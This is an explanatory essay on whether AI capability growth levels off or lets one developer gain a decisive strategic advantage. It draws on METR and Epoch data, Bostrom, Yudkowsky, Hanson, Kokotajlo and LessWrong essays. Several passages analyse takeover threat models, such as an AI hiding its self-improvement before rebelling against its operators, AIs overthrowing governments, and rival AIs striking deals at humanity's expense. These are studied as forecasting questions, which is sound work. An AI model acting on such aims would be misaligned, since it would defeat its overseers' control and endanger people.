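# Whether AI growth levels off or produces a single dominant developer

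## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new AI models every few months, and newer models have generally done better on tests than older ones. Forecasters disagree about how long this growth will last, and about whether it will leave many developers with comparable systems or one developer far ahead of the rest.

Much of the argument depends on a single chart. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models on software tasks and plots each model by its release date and the length of task it can complete, measured by the time a human programmer needs. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives lengths of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so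 each equal step upward multiplies the task length by the same factor. Steady doubling therefore appears as a straight line, and METR's points lie roughly along one.

Some readers think this line is the lower part of an S-shaped curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits such a curve to METR's data and puts the start of the slowdown at 6 June 2025, but concludes only that a plateau soon is plausible. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, replies that every such trend must eventually bend, but that this is no reason to think this one bends at the moment somebody happens to analyse it.

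Neither reading of the chart settles how many developers will remain, because the chart tracks models and doesn't show the gaps between companies. Predicting that number requires a further assumption. A reader who expects a plateau may assume that late starters will keep improving while the leader slows, so that many developers reach about the same level. A reader who expects the line to continue or steepen may assume that the leading system will help build its successor, so that its developer's lead grows. Either assumption could be false even if the reading of the chart is correct.

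### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its gain over any short period is a fixed percentage of its present size. The formula is

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt),

where x₀ is the starting value and r the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r, and it never changes. Savings at compound interest behave this way: at 7 percent a year a balance doubles about every ten years, whether it began at a hundred dollars or a hundred thousand.

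Logistic growth begins in nearly the same manner and then runs into a limit. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the formula in 1838 to describe populations:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

Here K is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches but does not pass, and m is the date of the midpoint. The graph looks like a stretched S, which is why it is called an "S-curve" or "sigmoid". A familiar example is the total number of cases in an epidemic, which grows quickly while almost everyone is still open to infection and slows as fewer people are left to infect. The rate of change is r · x · (1 − x/K). When x is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x nears K, that term shrinks towards zero, and so does the rate of change.

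The inflection point is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. On a logistic curve, it falls at exactly half the ceiling. The absolute gain per month peaks there, but the percentage gain falls from the start, at first too slowly to notice. If a quantity starts at 1, has a ceiling of 100, and initially doubles about once a year, it reaches 7.5 after three years, compared with 8 under pure doubling. It passes the inflection point after a little more than six and a half years and reaches 91 after ten, compared with 1,024 under pure doubling. Anyone who dates the inflection point of a logistic curve is therefore also predicting that the curve will never rise above twice its level on that date.

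Hyperbolic growth is faster than exponential growth in a specific sense: the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. The simplest formula is

x(t) = C / (T − t),

where C is a constant and T a fixed future date. The rate of change is x²/C, so that a quantity twice as large grows four times as fast. If T is ten years away, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the one after that fifteen months, and at T itself the formula gives infinity.

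A queue is an everyday example of hyperbolic growth, with the number of arrivals in place of time. Suppose a counter can serve an average of 60 customers an hour, and both arrivals and service times vary at random. With 30 arrivals an hour, the average customer spends 2 minutes there, including the wait. With 50 arrivals the average is 6 minutes, with 59 it is an hour, and at 60 there is no finite average. In practice, people give up and leave, or the shop opens a second counter. A hyperbolic formula can describe a process only until something like this intervenes. World population is the usual large-scale example. Some models treat its growth as hyperbolic until the early 1970s, on the reasoning that more people meant more inventors, whose inventions allowed the land to support still more people. The corresponding loop in AI would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the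 research that produces better AI systems.

### What the charts plot

Someone who claims that "AI" is growing exponentially, or is about to level off, has not said which quantity they mean. It could be an input, a measure of capability or an effect in the world, and these need not follow the same growth curve.

Inputs are what developers put into a model, mainly money and computing. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their day. Their training compute doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

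Measured capability is how well the finished model does on tests. METR's chart plots one such measure, the time horizon, which first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a statistical fit predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 percent.

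Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out how METR arrived at the number for the 228 tasks of its Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Software engineers attempted each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no usable timings and took an expert's figure instead. Each AI model then tried the tasks repeatedly without help, while an automatic scorer marked every run as a success or a failure. In METR's original method a curve relates the model's chance of success p to the human time t:

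log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t).

Each model has its own α and β. At a 50 percent chance of success, the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β).

METR's method ignores how long the AI takes, so a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model works for 12 hours. The logistic curve in the formula describes how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years follows an S-curve. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR uses release dates only to draw the chart, so the steady doubling is a pattern in the results and not an assumption of the method. The tasks mostly involve software. METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at its screen.

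The other measure that recurs in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single number per model, and a model gets a higher number by doing well on harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum, but a benchmark score cannot exceed 100 percent, so Epoch AI models the score on each benchmark as a logistic function of the index. It finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer separate good models from better ones.

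When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If this conversion holds and the best models gain a fixed number of points every year, their progress is a straight line on Epoch's chart, exponential growth in METR's hours, and an S-curve on any single benchmark. *General capability*, an essay, concludes pessimistically that the index and the time horizon give essentially the same picture on different vertical axes, and that neither really measures AI capability. Whether or not that is right, a flattening curve is evidence of a limit on AI only if the flattening does not come from the scale.

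Effects in the world, such as revenue, jobs, scientific results and military power, are another separate matter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models complete far shorter tasks in real research work than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. METR's November 2026 update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), moved towards less tidy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

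One of these quantities can level off while another keeps growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and additional compute for the rest. If that estimate is right, freezing compute would lengthen a doubling time of four months to almost nine. The slowdown might be worse, since researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Spending may also keep rising while each extra dollar buys less capability, and capability may keep rising while businesses are slow to use it. A plateau in test scores would not by itself make developers equal, because if two companies had equally good models and one owned most of the data centres, that company could still do far more with its model.

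### The best model, a concentrated market and lasting dominance

"Winning" is as poorly defined as "growth". A developer with the best model of the month has a technical lead, which is naturally measured in time. If a follower will reach the leader's present level three months from now, the lead is three months. How much that lead matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving, and the leader may lose it with the next release.

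A concentrated market is one in which a few sellers have most of the business. Economists call it an oligopoly when there are a few large sellers and a monopoly when there is only one. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. It approaches zero where many small firms compete and reaches 10,000 where one firm has the whole market. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which produce an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. That is well above the threshold, although none of the four firms comes close to controlling the market. A market can also stay this concentrated for years while a different developer takes the lead with the best model every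 few weeks.

Lasting dominance is a much stronger condition, and the literature has two terms for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says its powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A company with a complete monopoly on AI would therefore not be a singleton if a government could still tax it, break it up or seize its data centres. The term also covers more than one AI company taking over. It includes a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he includes all these routes and sets no date,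 so this should not be read as a forecast that one AI developer will win.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals combined. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* sets the threshold at complete world domination and adds that it depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage is an ability, and using it may produce a singleton. According to Bostrom, an agency with a decisive lead could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depends. On this account, a lead becomes permanent because its holder acts to keep it, regardless of how growth proceeds afterwards.

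The standard historical test case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to nuclear weapons in this respect, and notes that the United States declined to use its advantage while it had it. That advantage may not have been decisive. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, one participant objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have broken it. KatjaGrace made a point more directly relevant to AI companies, that the United States was a large fraction of the world to begin with, and no small group inside the bomb project could easily have used the bomb to dominate the world.

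Those who expect growth to level off hold that AI capability follows an S-curve and that followers approach the same ceiling as the leader, so many comparable systems will exist side by side. Others hold that growth compounds, because capable AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, until one developer or system gains a decisive strategic advantage and keeps it. The third view is that a handful of developers will stay close to one another whether growth levels off or compounds. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that many people in the industry are betting on several winners.

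## The case that growth levels off and leaves many comparable AIs

*Strengthening the Argument for Intrinsic AI Safety* sets out in detail the view that growth levels off and leaves many similar AIs. The user avturchin posted it on 7 August 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk is a main topic. He describes the essay as the strongest version he can give of "a viewpoint that isn't my own", which he attributes to several people, including an AI researcher he knows.

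One argument is that AI will grow like bacteria in a Petri dish, which multiply almost exponentially until their food runs short. On this view, most growth in complex systems follows this pattern, and the Earth's resources limit how intelligent machines can become. Near that limit, extra computing adds less and less capability. The first AI therefore loses its advantage as others approach the same limit, and none ends up ten times more capable than the rest. Many AIs of similar ability then have to bargain with one another and with people, and avturchin adds that such bargains would probably preserve humanity.

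Support for the general premise that technologies level off is thin. *S-Curves for Trend Forecasting*, another forum post, notes that the same curve appears in news analysis, company case studies and histories of technology, but warns that research on innovation is "notoriously low quality". Even if every technology levels off, that doesn't show when AI will do so or at what level. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when no country had enough reason to pay for the next generation. AI capability shows no such halt so far, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The case that AI will level off therefore depends on its particular reasons for expecting a limit.

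### Search problems that explode

According to avturchin, much of AI's progress has come from faster ways of searching through possible solutions, and the number of possibilities grows very rapidly as problems get larger. If every step of a plan offers ten options, a ten-step plan has ten billion versions and an eleven-step plan has a hundred billion. Neural networks delay this problem by predicting which options are worth exploring. Once researchers run out of such shortcuts, an AI could improve only by testing more candidates, as evolution does, and that takes more computing.

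A lead in computing would matter less as AIs search further ahead. An AI with b options per step and enough computing to check C plans can search log C / log b steps ahead. With ten options per step, a developer with ten times its rival's computing can search one step further. That extra step is a large advantage if the rival can search three steps ahead, but a small one if it can search a hundred. The extra step never disappears, however, and under this formula the search keeps getting deeper as long as computing grows. Diminishing returns therefore produce a plateau only if something also stops the growth of computing.

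Ramez Naam, whose criticism of METR's chart appeared above, put forward a related argument about AIs that design their successors. He supposed that an intelligence of 1 can build an intelligence of 2, and that the difficulty of building a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI of intelligence 2 does twice the work but faces the steeper cost, so each generation follows the rule

next = 2 · √present,

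which gives 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4. If difficulty rises with the cube, the sequence stops at 2.83.

Among other objections, the essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Naam's model holds computing power fixed. Naam acknowledged that he had left out new hardware. If each generation has twice the hardware of the one before, and the work it can do is proportional to its intelligence times its hardware, the rule becomes 2 · √(present × hardware). Intelligence then grows as 1, 2, 4, 8, with no ceiling, so square-law difficulty caps intelligence only where the AI cannot get more hardware.

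More broadly, Gwern criticizes arguments based on computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. For the hardest classes, no known method solves every large case exactly in a feasible time. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Gwern points out that people have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 had a route through 1,904,711 cities that came within 0.0474 percent of the best possible. The theory's discouraging results concern exact answers in the worst case, but a shipping company only needs good routes for the deliveries it actually makes.

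Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, the fixed multiples by which one machine outpaces another. Two AIs can face the same growth in difficulty while one runs a thousand times faster because it has specialised chips and better code. In the ten-option search above, the faster AI can search only three steps further in the same time. If computing time instead grows with the square of a problem's size, it can solve a problem about 32 times larger. The advantage of speed therefore depends on the problem, and few real tasks require checking every possibility.

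Small advantages can also decide contests. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with Komodo's 3358. The rating formula gives Komodo, a leading program in 2016, an expected score of 94 percent. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time. Gwern applies the same reasoning to investors with a one percent annual edge and to markets where the best product gets most sales.

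This reply seems to me to refute the claim that hard problems alone would hold AI near human ability, but it leaves open where progress would stop. Gwern accepts that physics sets some limit and asserts, without deriving it, that improvement will end above humanity's level. His point about small advantages separately weakens the S-curve argument, because AIs with nearly equal abilities need not be nearly equally successful.

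### Physical limits and an unpredictable world

Physics limits computing itself, avturchin argues. No signal travels faster than light, so a computer the size of the Earth could have only about ten "global thoughts" a second. The figure is reasonable if such a thought requires a signal to cross the planet and return, which takes light about 85 milliseconds. A computer the size of a football avoids this delay but is hard to cool, and any conventional computer must release a minimum amount of heat for each bit of information it erases.

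These limits are real, but they leave a great deal of room for growth. Light can cross a one-kilometre data centre and return about 150,000 times a second. A developer can also run many copies of an AI on separate machines, each working at full speed and exchanging results only occasionally. The essay answers that larger and more complex systems behave more chaotically. That is a claim about engineering, and the speed of light does not determine whether it is true.

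The two sides differ less than they seem to on how high the ceiling on AI ability must be to matter. *The Problem*, an essay warning of AI far beyond human ability, argues that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long, because computing power can sometimes be added by connecting ten times as many chips, which is easier than "expanding the human birth canal". But avturchin already grants that one AI could outperform any individual or group of people. He thinks that to take over, an AI would have to surpass humanity as a whole by orders of magnitude. He notes that a lone chimpanzee survives in the wild better than a lone human, and that people owe their power to cooperation and to knowledge kept over millennia. This fairly corrects comparisons between single brains, but it gives no reason to think that AI will level off below what a takeover requires, since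 many copies of an AI could also cooperate and keep what they learn.

More intelligence might help less and less, because practical success also takes time, money, knowledge and influence, and because the world is hard to predict. In weather forecasting, for example, if small errors double every two days, halving the error in today's measurements extends the useful forecast by two days, and a thousandfold improvement extends it by only about twenty. avturchin concludes that each increase in computing adds less intelligence than the last, and that each increase in intelligence adds less success.

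Someone who can act on an unstable process may not need to forecast it, though the forecasting limit holds for anyone who can only watch. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. The essay itself gives Napoleon as an example of a commander who coped with disorder by repeatedly observing, deciding and acting. This method favours whoever completes the cycle fastest, so an AI that reacts in seconds could gain from disorder.

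Reliance on resources other than intelligence also weakens the conclusion. According to avturchin, a less intelligent AI with more money or weapons may beat a more intelligent one. This supports the earlier point that equally good models would not make their developers equal.

### When a ceiling makes developers equal

Suppose that AI does approach a ceiling. Whether developers then become equal depends on what kind of ceiling it is, and the Petri dish is a poor guide here. Bacteria in a dish share one supply of food. Put two strains in the same dish, with populations x and y and room for K cells in all, and the logistic equation becomes

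dx/dt = r · x · (1 − (x + y)/K),
dy/dt = r · y · (1 − (x + y)/K).

Both strains grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio between their populations never changes. If the cells double every 20 minutes and one strain gets an hour's head start, it is ahead by eight to one when the other begins, and it is still ahead by eight to one when the food runs out and both stop growing.

Followers catch up with the leader only if each developer has its own limit and those limits are equal. A limit set by mathematics or by the design of a test applies to each developer separately and equally. For example, two programs that both play noughts and crosses perfectly will always draw. The essay, however, attributes its limit to "the Earth's resource constraints", and developers compete for chips and electricity much as bacteria compete for sugar. Limits set by cost also differ between developers,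 because one that can spend more will level off higher. Airspeed levelled off at the point where governments stopped paying for more, so a government willing to pay more might have had faster aircraft.

Followers must also be able to keep improving, which requires chips, power, skilled staff and some way to learn or rediscover the leader's methods. An export ban, a well-kept secret or a leader that buys up the available chips could make them level off early, even though no physical limit prevents them from going further.

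Even if growth levels off, the leader may shut out its rivals before they catch up. In the example from the previous section, a quantity starts at 1, doubles about once a year and has a ceiling of 100. Suppose a follower is on the same curve, one year behind. At first the leader's score is nearly twice the follower's. After twelve years the scores are 98 and 95, close to equal, as the essay predicts. But suppose that a score of 55 is enough to stop rivals from developing further. The leader reaches 55 shortly before the end of the seventh year, when the follower is at 38, and the scores may then never converge. Near-equality requires either a ceiling below the level at which a leader could shut others out, or a follower so close behind that the leader has no time to do it.

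avturchin does give a reason to doubt that an AI could shut others out. It could hardly conceal the self-improvement it would need before a rebellion, and it might need advanced nanotechnology to become superintelligent while needing superintelligence to invent the nanotechnology. He infers that cooperation would offer it better odds. This applies to an AI acting secretly against the people who run it. A company or government that used its AI openly to block competitors would have nothing to conceal, and it could start with the laws, money and armed force that it already had.

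Barnett holds a similar view. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he thinks it more likely than not that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs whose goals differ from ours to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property. His reasoning relies on the gains from trade and specialisation, so it could hold even if the S-curve argument fails. Its weak point is that institutions must stay strong enough for an AI to prefer working within them.

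### New curves and destructive competition

The essay ends with two objections to its own argument. One is that S-curves come in series. Computing moved from mechanical devices to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and to single chips, and each technology took over as the last one slowed. If each new curve also rises faster than the one before, avturchin writes, the total reaches "infinity" in finite time. The physical limits he cites elsewhere rule out a literal infinity, but a long enough series could still carry AI far past the point where any one method stalls. The recent acceleration may be the start of a new curve, since Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

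If growth follows a series of curves, each starting with a new method, that undermines the prediction of near-equality but doesn't establish that one developer wins. Whoever can use a new method first gains an advantage, and that may be the leader or a follower with less invested in the old method. According to avturchin, even a group of superintelligent AIs would be so close together that they would look like one from outside. Their exact number might then matter little to people, who would be far less capable.

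The other objection is that even a world with many AIs would be unsafe. It draws on what LessWrong users call "Moloch", competition in which everyone acts sensibly but the result is bad for all. In one version, AIs run an economy that neglects people because caring for them costs money. In another, rival AIs fight a war that destroys everything. One AI could also win a war or merge with the others, which would produce the singleton that the S-curve argument was meant to rule out. Having many comparable AIs at one time therefore doesn't guarantee having many later. The argument would also need a reason why the balance lasts, such as defences that take fewer resources than attacks. The essay's example is that language models can detect deceptive text written by other language models, but it offers no evidence that detection keeps pace with deception.

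### Whether many AIs would preserve humanity

The claim that these AIs would protect people is separate from the claim that there would be many of them. avturchin connects the two through trade. Suppose country A cares about pandas, and country B wants to stay on good terms with A. Country C might then refuse to deal with country D, which kills pandas, for fear that B would stop trading with C. In the same way, AIs that trade with an AI that values humans would have to cut off any AI that harmed people.

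The mechanism could work, but it assumes that at least one powerful AI cares about people and that the others would lose more by losing its business than they would gain from the harm. Having many AIs doesn't guarantee either. More AIs make it more likely that at least one cares, but also that at least one is dangerous. If developers train their systems in similar ways, the systems may all be indifferent to people.

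Direct trade between people and AIs is no safer a foundation. Noosphere89, another LessWrong user, argues that self-interest makes capitalism work tolerably well today because people's labour is worth something to others. If adding a person to a company of AIs made it less productive, selfish AIs would have no reason to hire anyone. Gwern makes the same point with a fable about two worms in a manure heap. One argues that far greater creatures are possible, and the other dismisses the idea, citing diminishing returns. A week later a developer buys the farm and builders flatten the heap, since the worms have nothing to offer in trade.

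The essay gives further reasons to doubt extinction. AIs would lose their electricity if they killed everyone before they had robots to run the power stations, and once they had those robots they would have little to fear from people. They might keep some humans to study, to display in zoos or to trade with aliens. An AI whose desires level off, as a person's appetite does, would have less reason to use up everything for a single goal. These reasons would apply equally to a world with one AI. The essay also sets a low standard, because a few people in a zoo would count as survival. avturchin himself distinguishes extinction from the many other harms AI could do.

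Humans are an example of many agents with similar abilities who depend on one another through trade, and they have driven many species extinct, as Gwern notes in another context.

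## The case that compounding growth produces one winner

In Naam's model, described above, AIs design their successors, but growth levels off because each new mind is so much harder to build than the last. The case for a single winner starts from the same process but assumes that the AIs' ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving them. The best-known version of this idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention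 people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

This argument is a reason to expect machines to surpass people, but not to expect one machine to surpass the others. For a single developer to win, four specific conditions must also hold. Each improvement in AI must help produce enough further improvement to keep the process going. The project that makes these improvements must keep most of the gain. Its lead must be long compared with the time its AI takes to improve. And its greater capability must give it power over rivals, including governments.

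### How much an AI gains by improving itself

Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, treats it as an open question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In his account, the answer depends on the return on investment, meaning how much ability an AI gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He compares this return to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

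The output doubled that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Without these late neutrons, k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reactor would have doubled its output every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on how soon returns arrive as well as how large they are. An AI that rewrites its own software might benefit within days, while one that needs a new chip factory waits for years. Yudkowsky's explosion requires large returns from quick sources, such as better code and computers that the AI can rent or steal.

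He sets out three possibilities. In the first, an AI that puts w units of work into its own design gets back only log(w). A million units then yield 13.8 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting the million plus those 13.8 yields practically the same 13.8, so the loop stalls at once. In the second, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and each AI contributes a little to growth that speeds up gradually everywhere. In the third, the quick returns are far above 1, and the first AI to reach them improves enormously before anyone else can respond.

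Yudkowsky favours the third, partly because of human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so further gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder. He also notes that people made every discovery from farming to computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could apply its discoveries to its own machinery. The second argument is stronger because it identifies a feedback that human economies have lacked. The evolutionary record shows only how hard each step was for natural selection, and Yudkowsky grants that the difficulty may change differently for engineers.

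Under her post on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace asked why intelligence should behave differently from money, since investors also reinvest their gains and get only steady exponential growth. One reader answered that redesigning one's own mind is a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern economy. This answer makes a change in the pace of growth believable, but it doesn't give a value for k, and neither does Yudkowsky. His median guess is that an explosion needs far more than a program that optimises other programs, but much less than an AI equal to many fast copies of John von Neumann.

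### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Strong self-improvement might still advance all developers together. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a series of blog posts that began in late 2008. Hanson holds that innovation comes in many small pieces, which many teams produce and which soon spread between firms. A better AI would therefore combine many improvements, most of them taken from other developers. One team could gain everything at once only if it alone made an exceptionally large innovation, which Hanson expects to be rare in AI, as it was in earlier businesses and software.

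Hanson disputes the premise that gains stay inside one project. He doesn't deny that growth could be fast, and according to Yudkowsky, he has predicted a world economy that takes between a month and a year to double.

Yudkowsky accepts that compounding knowledge does not always widen the leader's lead. He argues that the leading country does not pull ever further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year, against 3 percent for Australia's, because China could easily import knowledge that others already had. By contrast, genetic improvements in early humans could not spread to chimpanzees, so the gap between them kept widening.

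AI would resemble the human and chimpanzee case if there were few leading projects, they kept their research secret, and their designs differed too much for one AI to use another's improvements. It would resemble the case of China if designs were similar and developers earned more by selling an innovation than by hiding it. Yudkowsky compares this to Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it to himself.

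Yudkowsky's main reply to Hanson is that large and fast enough returns would make these objections irrelevant. Suppose a simple trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery. No competitor would find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer would gain more by using it than by selling it. Yudkowsky calls this case too extreme to be plausible, but he thinks a milder version could happen, in which the leader makes the decisive jump while its closest rival is only seven days behind, shutting that rival out.

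The reply is logically sound, but it works only if self-improvement brings very large and quick returns, which is also disputed. Otherwise, the outcome again depends on how easily improvements spread. Yudkowsky also gave some weight, though less, to the incompatibility of the AI designs of his day. That support has weakened, since the leading developers now build similar kinds of language model. In 2013 he conceded that open-source chess programs had sped up progress through sharing, and that this had moved him some way towards Hanson's view. However, leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they once did, which favours Yudkowsky's view.

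### Bostrom's route from a lead to a singleton

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book of 2014, supplies the steps between fast growth and a world with one power. He expresses the speed of an AI's improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom calls the point when the AI begins to supply most of it the "crossover". From then on, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Katja Grace notes that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project that pulls ahead must therefore gain most of its lead after the crossover.

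Whether it can do so depends on how long the rise to superintelligence takes. If it takes hours or days, Bostrom thinks one project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it takes decades, many will rise together, and if it takes months or years, either could happen. The relevant comparison is between the lead and the doubling time. When two projects follow the same exponential path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

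2^(lead / doubling time).

If two developers' capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 2.8 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader about 67 million times as capable. Computing power limits how quickly capability can double. If each new model takes three months to train, for example, a six-month lead gives the leader only two extra rounds of improvement.

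A project far enough ahead would have a decisive strategic advantage, but it would become a singleton only if it chose to use that advantage. Larks, a reader in KatjaGrace's discussion, drew on Bostrom's remarks about risk to explain why American restraint after 1945 may be a poor guide. The United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of dominating the world and being destroyed, but an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. This applies to an AI that acts on its own aims, whereas company directors who control their AI would presumably be as cautious as other people.

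### Kokotajlo's gradual takeoff

One developer might come to dominate without a sudden jump in AI progress. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) supposed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster, with continuous progress spread over many projects. He still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30 percent or more.

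Kokotajlo started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He says he is no historian, but he infers that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past three centuries. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead falls to between three years and about four months. In a forecast with similar implications, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) envisages AI producing a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took five years, a six-month lead would equal ten years of progress at the ordinary pace.

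Kokotajlo thought a project could build such a lead without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. It would use everyone's published discoveries and keep its own private. Leaks and spying would continue, but he saw no reason for them to speed up 10 to 100 times along with research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb.

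*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* corrects a mistake in its author's earlier argument, which confused a lead measured in private discoveries with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many private discoveries to stay one year ahead. The review compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. In the same way, a leading project's lead in time shrinks if it makes only a tenth of its progress itself and takes the rest from public research.

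Kokotajlo concluded that his central argument had failed, and that a takeoff spread over many projects tends to make a single winner less likely. He still thought that one corporation with about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to win, though he didn't derive that figure. The correction does show that the outcome depends heavily on what share of its progress the leader makes itself.

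In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, that share becomes very large. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AIs to automate its own research and stays ahead of its American competitors and of DeepCent, a Chinese one. In one ending, however, OpenBrain's AI still has to bargain with DeepCent's AI, and the two reach a deal at humanity's expense. A scenario like this can show that its steps are consistent with each other, but not how likely they are. Kokotajlo has since turned to ways of preventing the race. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040*, a roadmap he wrote with others for delaying superintelligence, has the United States and China be highly transparent about their AI research.

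### A new kind of AI in one place

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a sudden jump. He thinks that language models will never reach superintelligence and that someone will discover a different way of learning, closer to that of the human cortex. He cites the cortex as evidence that such a method exists, because it has a fairly uniform structure and, without any redesign, allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets.

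Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI by this method. He thinks that once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two years. He says *AI 2027* puts the research needed at millions of person-years. Byrnes doesn't rely on recursive self-improvement, though he expects it to make an already fast process somewhat faster.

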